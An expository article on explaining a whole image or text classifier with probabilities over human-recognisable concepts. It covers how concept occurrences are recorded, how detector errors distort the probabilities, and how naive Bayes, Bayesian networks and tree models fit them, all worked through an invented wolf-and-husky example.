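# Explaining a whole classifier with probabilities over learned concepts, and whether this helps users

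## What it means to explain a whole classifier in terms of concepts

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives sorting mail and grading homework as examples of classification by people. An image classifier categorises photographs, and a text classifier categorises documents. A global concept-based explanation describes how a classifier behaves over many inputs, in terms of properties that people can recognise, such as snow or a collar. A probabilistic explanation of this kind consists of statements like "the classifier labels 90 per cent of the photographs that contain snow as wolf".

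### Inside a classifier

Most current image and text classifiers are neural networks. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, enters the network as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. These numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums. The results are the layer's activations, called hidden activations if the layer lies between the input and the output. The last layer produces one score per category, and the category with the highest score becomes the label. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network labels most of a set of examples correctly.

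Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, write a classifier as f = g ∘ h, where h turns the input into hidden activations at some chosen layer and g turns those activations into the prediction. An engineer with access to the network can print all these activations, but the numbers mean nothing to a person. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe the network's state as a point in a space whose axes are pixels and activations, while people think in a space with other axes, such as striped or curly. They define an interpretation as a map from the first space to the second, and expect any such map to miss some things.

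People want an explanation of a whole classifier because it can give mostly correct labels for a bad reason. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained such a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. They then put together ten test photographs, and the classifier labelled eight correctly.

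### One prediction or all of them

A local explanation accounts for a single prediction. LIME, a method from Ribeiro and colleagues, cuts a photograph into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of patches, and runs the classifier on each altered copy. It then fits a linear formula to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The explanation is the set of patches with the largest positive weights in the formula.

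A global explanation covers many predictions at once. It may cover every input the classifier could receive, or just one class. In *ProToMEx* (2026), a global explanation describes the classifier's general behaviour for an entire class without reference to any one instance. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) also allows a global technique to cover a subgroup of the data.

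Local explanations can lead people to a general conclusion. Ribeiro and colleagues showed the ten wolf and husky photographs to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing any explanations, 12 of them mentioned snow as something the classifier might use; afterwards 25 did. But the experimenters had made sure the ten included the two most telling cases, a wolf without snow and a husky with it. A user with 50,000 predictions has to find those cases first. Kim and colleagues raise a similar problem with saliency maps, which mark how much each pixel of one picture mattered. To learn how important ears are for the label "cat", a person has to go through the maps one by one, and the maps for two cats may conflict.

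One remedy is to pool the local explanations. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, group explanations that rank the input features similarly and report the size of each group. They tested this on artificial data in which only feature A predicted the class for 75 per cent of cases and only feature B for the rest. Their method split 2,000 test cases into 1,436 for which the classifier relied on A and 564 for which it relied on B, which is close to the true proportions. A single ranking for the whole population would not have separated the two groups.

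Pooled explanations can still be very long. Vasu and Mangannavar (2026), in *GLARE*, say that an accurate global explanation of a deep network may need thousands of rules. They argue that users seldom want to read it all and instead want answers to specific questions, such as whether the model relies on background snow to classify wolves. This is a reason to put a global explanation in a form that people can query, such as probabilities over concepts.

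### Concepts, and where they occur

A concept here is a property that people can recognise in an input. Kůr and colleagues define it formally as a function that takes an input and returns a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), with values in between showing the degree to which the concept is present. This definition doesn't specify which functions count as concepts. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) says that a precise definition is not easy and lists desirable properties instead. Examples of a concept should mean something on their own, and mean roughly the same thing to different people. They should also resemble one another more than they resemble examples of other concepts. The paper also lists importance, meaning that the concept must be present for a class to be predicted correctly. Unlike the other properties, importance depends on the classifier as well as on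 the people looking at the pictures, and it is usually what an explanation is supposed to find out.

In practice, people often define a concept with examples. Kim and colleagues collect pictures that show the concept (in some experiments, only 30 from a search engine) and train a small detector to distinguish the classifier's activations on these pictures from its activations on random ones. Other methods first look for recurring patterns in the activations, which people then name. In their survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) relay the warning that either kind of method may detect a concept in the activations that the classifier doesn't use.

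An explanation's vocabulary limits what it can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". A list of present and absent patches can't explain this label, because the tone covers the whole picture. Someone who included "sepia" among the concepts would spot the pattern immediately.

A concept occurrence is the recorded presence or absence of one concept in one input. Collecting occurrences requires a set of inputs, called the probe dataset. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a dataset with concept labels, typically different from the data that trained the classifier. The choice of probe dataset affects the explanation. In one example from the paper, the top concepts for a scene classifier's hockey arena label were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one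 probe dataset, and plaything and road with another.

The result is an occurrence table with one row per input, one column per concept, and a last column for the predicted label, which is the class the classifier assigned, whether or not it was correct. In *What do You Mean?*, Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers supply the concepts for a similar structured record. They did this because, according to the paper's companion page, users must interpret highlighted image patches by hand, and existing methods typically do not support questions about several concepts together.

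Everything so far assumes that the classifier is already trained, and explaining it at that stage is called post-hoc explanation. The alternative is explanation by design, where the concepts are built into the classifier. In a concept bottleneck model, the network first estimates how far each concept is present and then computes the label from those estimates alone. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that if the second step is a single layer of weights, each weight can serve as the global importance of one concept for one class. Kim and colleagues point out that an organisation with an accurate working model may not want to replace it. Counting works for both kinds of model. For models explainable by design, *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (2021) builds global explanations from pairs of class and concept that often occur together,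 such as killer whale and ocean.

### A thousand photographs

The following numbers are invented. A classifier has labelled 1,000 photographs "wolf" or "husky", and someone has noted whether each one contains snow and whether it contains forest. Adding up the rows of the occurrence table gives four groups.

| Snow | Forest | Photographs | Predicted wolf | Predicted husky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
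| yes | yes | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| yes | no | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| no | yes | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| no | no | 400 | 40 | 360 |

A joint probability is the share of all photographs with a particular combination of values. Snow, forest and the label wolf occur together in 360 of the 1,000 photographs, so P(snow, forest, wolf) = 0.36. The last two columns hold eight such combinations, and their probabilities add up to 1.

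Ignoring some of the columns gives a marginal probability. Snow appears in 400 + 100 = 500 photographs, so P(snow) = 0.50. The same kind of count gives P(forest) = 0.50 and P(wolf) = 0.50.

A conditional probability is a share within a part of the table. To find how often the label is wolf given snow, one keeps the 500 photographs with snow and counts the wolves among them, 360 + 90 = 450. In symbols,

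P(wolf | snow) = P(wolf, snow) / P(snow) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90.

The probability of a label given certain concepts can differ from the probability of those concepts given the label. A photograph containing both snow and forest is labelled wolf with probability 360/400 = 0.90, while a photograph labelled wolf contains both snow and forest with probability 360/500 = 0.72.

For forest the count is 360 + 10 = 370 wolves among 500 photographs, so P(wolf | forest) = 0.74.

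An example from Ribeiro and colleagues shows why the last column has to hold predicted labels. They examined a text classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. The word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject, appeared in 22 per cent of the training texts (a marginal probability of 0.22), and 99 per cent of those texts were in the atheism class (a conditional probability of 0.99). Both probabilities describe the training data, not the classifier, because the classes are the true ones. They show that the word was a strong predictor of atheism in that data, but explanations of individual predictions were needed to show that the classifier used it. On a new collection of web pages about religion, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3 per cent.

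Conditional probability can also measure local and global explanations on the same scale. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) starts with one input and a small set of features. The local relevance of those features is the probability that the classifier gives the same label to this input and to another drawn at random from those that match it on the chosen features. Their global relevance is the average of this probability over all inputs. In the paper's example of a loan model, income alone may be enough to explain one applicant's refusal, but explaining decisions well for applicants in general requires both income and the debt-to-income ratio.

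When snow is the only chosen feature, a snowy photograph labelled wolf has local relevance 0.90, because nine in ten snowy photographs get that label. The 50 snowy photographs labelled husky have local relevance 0.10. Among the photographs without snow, the 450 labelled husky have local relevance 0.90 and the 50 labelled wolf have 0.10. The global relevance of snow is the average over all thousand photographs, (900 × 0.90 + 100 × 0.10) / 1,000 = 0.82. This average is fairly high, even though snow is a very poor explanation of the label for 100 of the photographs.

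A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a decision tree or a short list of rules, fitted to imitate the classifier's outputs. Here the rule "wolf if there is snow, otherwise husky" gives the same label as the classifier for 900 of the 1,000 photographs, so its fidelity, or how closely it matches the classifier, is 0.90. Koriche and Bounia distinguish a surrogate, which should reproduce the classifier's labels, from their explanation, which should pick out the features that determine those labels. Snow scores 0.90 by the first measure and 0.82 by the second.

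A surrogate of this kind predicts a label from concepts. The joint distribution also shows, for example, how often forest accompanies snow and which concepts are common among the photographs labelled husky. With two concepts, a person can read all of this off the table. Ramaswamy and colleagues show an explanation of one bedroom prediction that weighs 37 concepts, and 37 yes-or-no concepts allow about 137 billion combinations. Almost every row of such a table would be empty, so a statistical model is needed to estimate the missing probabilities.

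Even with two concepts and no empty rows, the figure of 0.74 for forest is correct but hard to interpret. One reader will conclude that the classifier has learned to treat trees as a sign of wolves. Another will notice that 400 of the 500 forest photographs also contain snow, and will want to edit the trees out of a picture and run the classifier again, instead of only observing which pictures have trees. What can anyone infer about a classifier from probabilities like these? Do the probabilities help people understand the classifier better, for example well enough to predict its label for a photograph they have not seen?

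## Recording which concepts occur in which inputs

In the running example, somebody noted whether each of 1,000 photographs contained snow and whether it contained forest. With 50 concepts and 50,000 photographs, the same job would take 2.5 million judgements. Researchers therefore ask people to label only selected parts of a sample of pictures, reuse labels that a dataset already has, or use a program to detect the concepts. The resulting tables differ, partly because the methods produce different errors and partly because "occurs" doesn't mean the same thing in all of them.

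### Visible in the picture, or relied on by the network

"Forest occurs" can mean either that the photograph shows forest or that forest lies in the region the network relied on for its label. Balayn and colleagues use the second meaning. They have people label only the areas that a saliency map marks, because labelling whole pictures costs more and adds concepts that may be unrelated to the classifier's behaviour.

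This choice can reverse a result. Suppose the network in the example relies on snow when there is any, and otherwise on whatever is behind the animal. If "occurs" means that the network relied on the concept, forest occurs only in the 100 photographs that have forest and no snow, and the classifier labelled 10 of those as wolf.

| | Forest visible | Forest relied on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs with forest recorded | 500 | 100 |
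| Share of these labelled wolf | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Share of the others labelled wolf | 0.26 | 0.54 |

Forest is a sign of wolf in one column and of husky in the other, although the photographs and labels are the same. Both figures are correct, but the 0.74 includes many photographs where the network ignored the forest, while the 0.10 covers only those where the network relied on it. The meaning of "no" also differs. When "yes" means that the network relied on the forest, "no" includes 400 photographs that contain forest.

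A table of the concepts a classifier relied on also inherits the errors of the saliency maps. In one test by Balayn and colleagues, the classifier had learned to use text that the researchers had stamped on photographs of pedestrians. "Coat" also came out as weakly associated with the label, because coats always appeared right next to the text.

### People naming what the network used

Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, let people decide what the concepts are. The study covered 12 species from a network that recognises birds. A late layer has 4,096 activations, too many for anyone to sort through. For each species, the researchers trained a small extra layer that compresses the activations into five numbers, whose weighted sum closely reproduces the network's score for that species. This did not reduce accuracy on any of the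 12. For each photograph, they kept the smallest set of numbers that made up at least 90 per cent of the positive part of the score, usually one to three, and mapped the pixels responsible for each.

Five annotators saw all the maps for a species together, sorted them into groups that made sense, and named the groups. They could leave out any map they found confusing. Each photograph's row in the table lists the names that its maps received.

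In one annotator's table, "eye" appeared together with "closed wing" for 57 per cent of the Laysan albatross photographs, and "eye" appeared alone for 88 per cent of the black-capped vireo photographs. An expert can use these figures to judge whether the eye is enough to identify a vireo. The percentages are based on photographs that truly show each species. The network mislabelled some photographs, with accuracy ranging from 65 to 96 per cent across the 12 species, so they only approximate the probabilities given the predicted label.

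For most species, the five annotators left 20 to 40 per cent of the maps unnamed, for instance because a map marked the edge of the picture or an unclear piece of background. They mostly left out the same maps. An unnamed map is a missing value, and recording it as "no" makes some concepts seem rarer than they are.

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues compared two annotators by pairing their groups so that as many maps as possible fell into matching groups. When each group could have only one partner, 78 per cent of the maps that both people had named fell into matching groups. This rose to 91 per cent when one group could match several, as when one person's "wing" covered another's "open wing" and "body". The names of the paired groups meant the same thing only 57 per cent of the time. People agreed fairly well about which maps belong together but less well about what to call them, so matching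 column names alone is not a reliable way to merge two people's tables.

The naming step was also necessary because only about half of the named maps had the most common name for the number they came from. A column recording "number three is active" would therefore have mixed several concepts. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues did not test whether the names help anyone understand the network, but a 2021 user study tested this.

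### Crowd workers and a table for statistics

Balayn and colleagues designed their method so that crowd workers could name the concepts. Workers see saliency maps for a random sample of pictures, draw a box around each recognisable thing in the marked areas, and give it a type and attributes, such as "hair" with "black" and "short". Software then corrects the spelling and merges words with similar meanings, though it makes some mistakes, such as grouping a lobster's antenna with words about network infrastructure. Each type, attribute and combination becomes a yes-or-no column, so a user can ask about crosses, anything orange, or only orange crosses.

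For each column, a chi-square test checks whether the concept and the predicted label could be independent. It compares the counts in the table with the counts expected under independence:

χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected.

In the running example, if snow and label were independent, each of their four combinations would contain 250 photographs. The actual counts are 450, 50, 50 and 450, so χ² = 4 × 200² / 250 = 640. Cramér's V converts χ² to a score between 0 and 1. With two labels and a yes-or-no concept, V = √(χ²/n), which gives √(640/1,000) = 0.80 for snow.

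Forest gets a fairly high V of 0.48 by the same calculation, even though it makes no difference to the label once one knows whether there is snow. The method can also test combinations by adding columns for the absence of a concept and for pairs of concepts. Rule mining and decision trees search for longer combinations, but with 78 visual elements and only 300 pictures, the trees overfitted, meaning they learned patterns that occurred in the sample by chance.

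To test the method, Balayn and colleagues planted patterns for it to find. For a classifier that tells women from men, they stamped a date on pedestrian photographs of women and a date with a time on those of men. Hour and minute scored highest, with a V of 0.93. The method also recovered three other planted patterns, including one in which only the combination of a stamp's colour and content indicated the class. Concepts that looked irrelevant always scored below 0.2. However, the researchers labelled the salient regions for these tests themselves, knowing which patterns they had planted.

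Balayn and colleagues tested crowd workers separately, on a classifier of sharks, lobsters and tench (a freshwater fish) that had been pushed towards using backgrounds. The workers' labels revealed the main biases, such as water for sharks and plates for lobsters. At the finest level of detail, though, 48% of the workers' significant concepts matched the researchers' own (precision), and the workers found 61% of the researchers' concepts (recall). The researchers attributed most of the mismatch to vocabulary, since workers wrote "oyster" and "shrimp" where the researchers had "shellfish".

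That is a reasonable defence of the list of concepts, but not of the numbers. Splitting a concept over three columns gives each column a smaller count, and the workers' values of V were off by 0.18 on average. The level of detail changes the values even when everyone uses the same words. Separate shark parts had values of about 0.65 or lower, and merging them into one concept gave 0.83.

### Labels that already exist

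Some datasets come with concept labels. In ADE20K, a collection of photographs of scenes, people have outlined and named the objects, so a program can fill the "tree" column by checking which pictures have an outline with that name. This records what is visible and takes almost no extra work, but the labels may be too coarse. When Balayn and colleagues tried a program that outlines objects automatically, it treated an ambulance as a single object and called it a bus. It did not separately label the stripes and flashing lights, which probably matter more to a classifier.

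Existing labels can also describe a whole class instead of a single picture. In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested a method on bee photographs, giving every bee in a group the same concept labels. Every bee in the hairy-leg group is labeled as having dense hair on its hind legs, even if the photograph doesn't show the legs. In a table made from such labels, the probability of dense hair given a hairy-leg bee is 1 regardless of what the photographs show.

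### Directions in activation space

A program can also look for concepts in the network's activations. Kim and colleagues train a small detector on example pictures, and this detector defines a direction in activation space. A photograph scores higher for the concept the further its activations lie along that direction, and a cut-off turns the score into yes or no. Somebody has to supply the examples, which is difficult for combinations such as ambulances with a cross sign but no sky in the background.

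*CRAFT* (2023) describes a method that finds directions without examples. It works as follows for one label:

1. Collect pictures to which the classifier gave the label, and cut random crops from them.
2. Run the crops through the network up to a chosen layer and put the activations in a matrix A, with one row per crop.
3. Approximate A by a product UWᵀ in which no entry of U or W is negative. The columns of W are the directions, and each row of U holds the amounts of each direction in one crop.
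4. For a new picture, keep W fixed and solve for the amounts.

The amounts are graded, so the table again needs a cut-off. When *CRAFT* splits a concept into finer ones, it counts the tenth of crops with the highest amounts of the concept as containing it. Filling an occurrence table by the same rule would give every concept a marginal probability of 0.10 across the full set of crops, regardless of what was in the pictures.

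A "yes" in such a column means that the activations contain a particular pattern. It does not mean that a person would see the named concept, such as forest, in the picture, or that the classifier uses the pattern.

### Dictionaries from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders can find thousands of such directions at once. Many current image networks divide a picture into a grid of patches and compute a list of activations hᵢ for each patch i. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network trained on these lists. Its encoder turns hᵢ into a code zᵢ, a much longer list in which nearly all entries are zero. Its decoder multiplies the code by a dictionary D, which contains one direction per entry, to get back an approximation of hᵢ. In the basic version, training minimises

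sum over all patches of ‖hᵢ − zᵢD‖² + λ‖zᵢ‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values in the code, multiplied by a constant λ, which keeps most entries at zero. Each entry, usually called a feature, is a candidate concept that somebody still has to name. A simple way to fill the table is to enter "yes" for grass if the grass feature is active in at least one patch.

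Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, object that nothing in this sum connects one patch to another. Minimising it amounts to assuming that each patch gets its concepts independently of its neighbours. Shuffling the patches of a picture, and their codes in the same way, leaves the sum unchanged. Training therefore does not favour a feature that covers a whole lawn over one that covers scattered bits of it.

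Real patches are not independent, since the patch next to a patch of grass is usually grass. Mencattini and colleagues found the same dependence in the activations of DINOv2, an image network. A patch's neighbours predicted its activations better than the same number of patches drawn at random from the same picture. They argue that treating patches as independent is one reason why features have holes and why several features often share one object. They also name another cause, the pressure to reconstruct activations from very few features, which can favour features that mix concepts.

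Holes cause few errors in an occurrence table if one active patch is enough for a "yes", but splitting causes more. If one feature responds to grass in half of the grassy pictures and a second feature responds to it in the rest, each feature's column misses half of the grassy pictures.

The proposed remedy, the spatial sparse autoencoder, writes each code as a sum zᵢ = sᵢ + rᵢ. The encoder estimates the smooth part sᵢ from the neighbouring patches without looking at patch i itself, and then computes the local part rᵢ from whatever the smooth part failed to reconstruct. For each pair of neighbouring patches i and j, training adds a penalty proportional to

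‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² − ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖².

This penalty is small when neighbours have similar smooth parts and different local parts. A further penalty on the size of the local parts stops the negative term from growing without limit.

Mencattini and colleagues first tried this on artificial data whose concepts they knew, making 300 matched comparisons for each of four common types of sparse autoencoder. The spatial version recovered the concepts better, as measured by F1 (which combines precision and recall), in every comparison for three of the types and in 85 per cent for the fourth. The artificial data favoured the spatial version to some degree because it consisted of smooth and local parts, although the researchers avoided generating it from the exact assumptions of their method.

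The results on real photographs are therefore more informative. For each object class in ADE20K, the researchers found the feature that detected it best and divided that feature's F1 score by the score of a simple detector trained directly on the labels. For one common type of autoencoder, the spatial version raised this ratio from 57.5 to 65.4 per cent. A measure of how well codes follow object boundaries rose from 15.5 to 25.9. A language model also rated the features as more interpretable, but no people took part. However, the spatial version reconstructed the activations less accurately, especially their fine spatial detail. That could matter for a small concept like a collar, although the local part of the code is meant to capture such concepts.

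Even after the improvement, the best feature for a class averages about two thirds of the F1 of a detector trained on labels, so a table filled this way is likely to have many wrong entries.

### What detector errors do to the probabilities

Suppose a program now fills the snow column of the running example. It detects snow in 90 per cent of the photographs that have it (hits) and in 10 per cent of those that don't (false alarms). The forest column remains correct. On average, the detector produces these counts:

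| Snow | Forest | Photographs | Snow detected | Snow detected and predicted wolf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | 400 | 360 | 324 |
| yes | no | 100 | 90 | 81 |
| no | yes | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| no | no | 400 | 40 | 4 |

The detector finds snow in 500 photographs. This is also the number that actually contain snow, but the detector wrongly includes some photographs without snow and misses an equal number with it. The classifier labelled 410 of the 500 detected photographs as wolf, so P(wolf | detected snow) = 410/500 = 0.82, whereas the true P(wolf | snow) is 0.90.

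The error also makes forest appear to affect the label when it doesn't. Among the photographs with detected snow, the share labelled wolf is 325/370 = 0.88 with forest and 85/130 = 0.65 without it. With the true snow column, both shares are 0.90. The false difference arises because the detector is right more often in forest photographs, where 97 per cent of its detections are real snow, against 69 per cent in the others. A reader of the table would conclude that the classifier uses trees as well as snow, and more photographs would only make the reader more confident of this.

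These figures are based on the assumption that the detector's errors depend only on whether there is snow, not on the forest, the label or anything else in the picture. Under that assumption, we can correct the count for the detector's errors. If x of the 500 photographs labelled wolf really contain snow, the detector should report snow in 0.9x + 0.1(500 − x) of them. It reported 410, so x = 450, which is the true count.

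The assumption can easily fail. The wolf classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues responded to light backgrounds as well as to snow, and a snow detector might do the same. If the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same but all 50 false alarms fell on the 50 snowless photographs labelled wolf, P(wolf | detected snow) would be 455/500 = 0.91. The correction would then give about 506 snowy photographs among the 500 labelled wolf, which is impossible. In a less extreme case, it would give a wrong but plausible number.

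Mirhaji and colleagues' explanation method, FLUENT, accounts for how reliable its concept detectors are. Experts supply concepts and rules, such as that a bumble bee has a fuzzy body and no dense hair on its hind legs. FLUENT trains a detector for each concept and tests it on pictures with known concept labels. The hit rate is the fraction of pictures with the concept in which the detector finds it, and the false-alarm rate is the fraction of pictures without the concept in which the detector wrongly finds it.

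To score a rule for a new picture, FLUENT goes through every combination of true concepts that would satisfy the rule. It multiplies the probability of each concept's true state by the probability that the detector would give its actual output in that state, and adds up the products. It then multiplies the sum by the probability that the classifier would give its actual label to a member of the rule's class. The rule with the highest score becomes the explanation.

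The calculation includes the frequency of a concept because it affects how likely a detection is to be correct. If half of all photographs contain snow, a detection by the snow detector is correct with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.90. If only 5 per cent do, that probability falls to 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095) = 0.32. FLUENT also assumes that each detector's errors depend only on its own concept, which Mirhaji and colleagues call an approximation.

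FLUENT was tested with 12 pretrained networks. On artificial images with 16 concepts and six rules, its results depended heavily on the quality of the concept detectors. Two versions of one network both classified more than 94 per cent of the images correctly. In one, the detectors were 93.3 per cent accurate on average and FLUENT picked the right rule for 93.7 per cent of the images. In the other, those figures were 56.9 and 54.0 per cent. With a classifier that was right only 39.0 per cent of the time, the chosen rule's class was right for 85.3 per cent of the images. On the bee photographs, the chosen rule's class was less accurate than the classifier's own label for all 12 networks, by 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points. The bee results are uncertain because all 600 test pictures were also among those used to estimate how often the classifier errs.

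The last column of an occurrence table records the classifier's own labels, right or wrong, so FLUENT's labels don't belong in the table even where they are more accurate. FLUENT keeps the original label next to the chosen rule, and Mirhaji and colleagues state that the rule does not reconstruct the classifier's internal reasoning. The reliability estimates are still useful for correcting the concept columns.

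## Statistical models of concepts and labels together

Even an occurrence table with no errors has gaps when there are many concepts. With k yes-or-no concepts and two possible labels, there are 2^(k+1) combinations. Their probabilities add up to 1, so the full table has 2^(k+1) − 1 free parameters to estimate from the data. The running example has 7, and 1,000 photographs are plenty for estimating them. Twenty concepts would require 2,097,151, so even 50,000 photographs would leave most cells empty. If a combination of concepts never occurs in the data, P(wolf | combination) is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero.

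A statistical model fills the gaps by assuming that most concepts don't depend directly on one another. This reduces the number of parameters, but if an assumption is wrong, some of the probabilities will be too.

### One concept at a time

The simplest summary takes each label and each concept separately:

P(concept | label) = photographs with both / photographs with the label.

Snow has a probability of 0.90 given wolf and 0.10 given husky. For forest, the probabilities are 0.74 and 0.26. Fitting this model means counting how often each concept appears with each label, and k concepts give 2k probabilities.

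Many class-level explanations are averages of this sort, but with graded values instead of yes or no. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) trains a logistic regression for each concept to estimate, from a layer's activations, the probability that the concept is present in an image. It then averages these estimates over all images of a class to get the concept's prevalence in that class. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) averages concept activations over a random sample of each class. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) ranks concepts by their average contribution to a class. The top concepts often include the class name itself, such as "cliffs" for cliff, which is correct but hardly informative. As with the occurrence table, these averages describe the classifier only if the images are grouped by predicted label.

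*Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) reads a classifier's weights in a similar way. Its classifier scores each class by a weighted sum of concept activations, and the paper takes a positive weight to mean that the concept co-occurs with the class in the dataset. The paper calls this a rough interpretation, and the running example shows how rough it can be. The formula

log [P(wolf) / P(husky)] = −2.20 + 4.39 × snow + 0 × forest

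reproduces the label shares in all four rows of the table. Forest gets a weight of zero even though it co-occurs with wolf, because a weight compares photographs that agree on every other concept.

Separate counts also don't determine how often concepts occur together. Of the 500 photographs labelled wolf, 450 have snow and 370 have forest, so anywhere from 320 to 370 could have both.

### Naive Bayes counts snow twice

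Naive Bayes closes this gap with the assumption that concepts are independent of one another within each label:

P(label, c₁, …, cₖ) = P(label) × P(c₁ | label) × … × P(cₖ | label).

It has 1 + 2k parameters, so 5 in the running example and 41 for twenty concepts, and all of them are simple shares. For a photograph with snow and forest, the product for wolf is 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.74 = 0.333, and the product for husky is 0.50 × 0.10 × 0.26 = 0.013. This gives

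P(wolf | snow, forest) = 0.333 / (0.333 + 0.013) = 0.96.

The table gives 0.90. Snow correctly multiplies the odds of wolf by 9, but forest multiplies them by another 2.8. Forest is a sign of wolf only because it tends to accompany snow, so naive Bayes has counted the evidence from snow twice. The model also gives 0.76 for snow without forest, where the table again gives 0.90, and a reader would conclude that the classifier uses forest. With ten concepts that all tend to accompany snow, the probability for a typical snowy photograph would be close to 1.

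### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network lets its designer choose which dependences to keep. It is a directed graph without loops in which every variable is a node. An arrow from one node to another makes the first a parent of the second, and each variable has a table of its probabilities given its parents. The joint probability is the product of the entries:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

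Suppose snow points to forest and to the label. The joint distribution is then P(snow) P(forest | snow) P(label | snow), with these five parameters:

- P(snow) = 0.50
- P(forest | snow) = 0.80 and P(forest | no snow) = 0.20
- P(wolf | snow) = 0.90 and P(wolf | no snow) = 0.10

For snow, forest and wolf, the product is 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.36, which matches the table exactly, as do the products for the other seven combinations. Naive Bayes is also a Bayesian network, with an arrow from the label to each concept. Here it has the same number of parameters and differs only in where the arrows are placed.

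| Model | Parameters | P(wolf given snow and forest) | P(wolf given snow, no forest) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full table | 7 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Naive Bayes | 5 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Snow points to forest and label | 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Once the graph is fixed, fitting the model again means counting. Each entry is a share of the photographs in which the parents have the given values. A variable with m yes-or-no parents has 2^m such entries, so a label with twenty parents would need more than a million. A network with an arrow between every pair of variables can represent any table but doesn't reduce the number of entries, while a sparse one can't represent the dependences it omits. If the classifier chose wolf only when exactly one of snow and forest was present, the network above couldn't represent this rule, because it has no arrow from forest to the label. Berthier and colleagues have applied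 the same kind of model to features from hidden layers.

### Small counts

Some of the shares in these tables rest on very few photographs. Suppose three of the thousand contain a sledge and the classifier labelled all three wolf. The raw estimates are then P(wolf | sledge) = 3/3 = 1 and P(sledge | husky) = 0/500 = 0. In naive Bayes a single zero makes the product zero, so a sledge would rule out husky whatever else is in the picture.

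Smoothing adds a small number a to every count:

(count + a) / (total + a × number of possible values).

With a = 1, P(wolf | sledge) falls to 4/5 = 0.80, while P(wolf | snow) changes only from 0.900 to 451/502 = 0.898. With a = 0.1, P(wolf | sledge) is 0.97. For rare concepts, the analyst's choice of a largely determines the estimated probability, so an explanation should give the counts next to the probabilities.

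### Why several graphs fit equally well

The graphs "forest → snow → label" and "label → snow → forest" fit the running example exactly as well as the one above, and also have five parameters. In all three, snow connects the other two variables, and forest and the label are independent once snow is known. In general, two graphs can represent the same distributions if they connect the same pairs of variables and contain the same colliders, which are variables with two parents that have no arrow between them. The graph "forest → snow ← label" has a collider at snow, and it doesn't fit the example because it makes forest and the label independent. P(wolf | forest) would then be 0.50, but the table gives 0.74.

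Knowing how the labels were produced rules out some arrows. The classifier computes the label from the picture, so an arrow from the label to snow can't describe a cause. But the counts in the table don't help to choose between "snow → forest" and "forest → snow".

When nobody knows the graph, a program can search for one, a task called structure learning. A common method scores each graph by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, minus a penalty of ½ ln n per parameter, where n is the number of photographs. In the running example, the five-parameter network scores about 73 points higher than naive Bayes because it fits better, and about 7 points higher than the full table because it has fewer parameters. The three equivalent graphs get the same score. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ directed graphs without loops, so programs usually change one arrow at a time and keep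 the changes that raise the score. This search can stop at a graph that doesn't have the highest possible score.

### Undirected models and trees

An undirected model avoids the question of direction. It codes "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, does the same with the two labels, and gives each variable and each connected pair a weight:

P(x) = (1/Z) exp(sum of θᵢxᵢ + sum of θᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ).

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The model is log-linear because the logarithm of P(x) is a weighted sum. A fitting program adjusts the weights until the model's frequencies for single variables and connected pairs match those in the data. Computing Z by brute force means adding up one term for each of the 2^(k+1) combinations, so with many concepts the program usually has to approximate.

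Fitting is much easier if the connections form a tree, with no loops. *Learning a Tree-Structured Ising Model in Order to Make Predictions* (Bresler and Karzand, 2016) studies trees in which every variable is "yes" half of the time, as in the running example. The weight of a connection then depends only on the correlation between its two variables, which is the share of photographs in which they agree minus the share in which they disagree. Snow and wolf agree in 900 photographs and disagree in 100, so their correlation is 0.80. For snow and forest it is 0.60. In such a tree, the correlation between two variables is the product of the correlations along the path between them, and the correlation between forest and wolf is indeed 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. Two weights, 1.10 for snow and wolf and 0.69 for snow and forest, reproduce the frequencies of all eight combinations.

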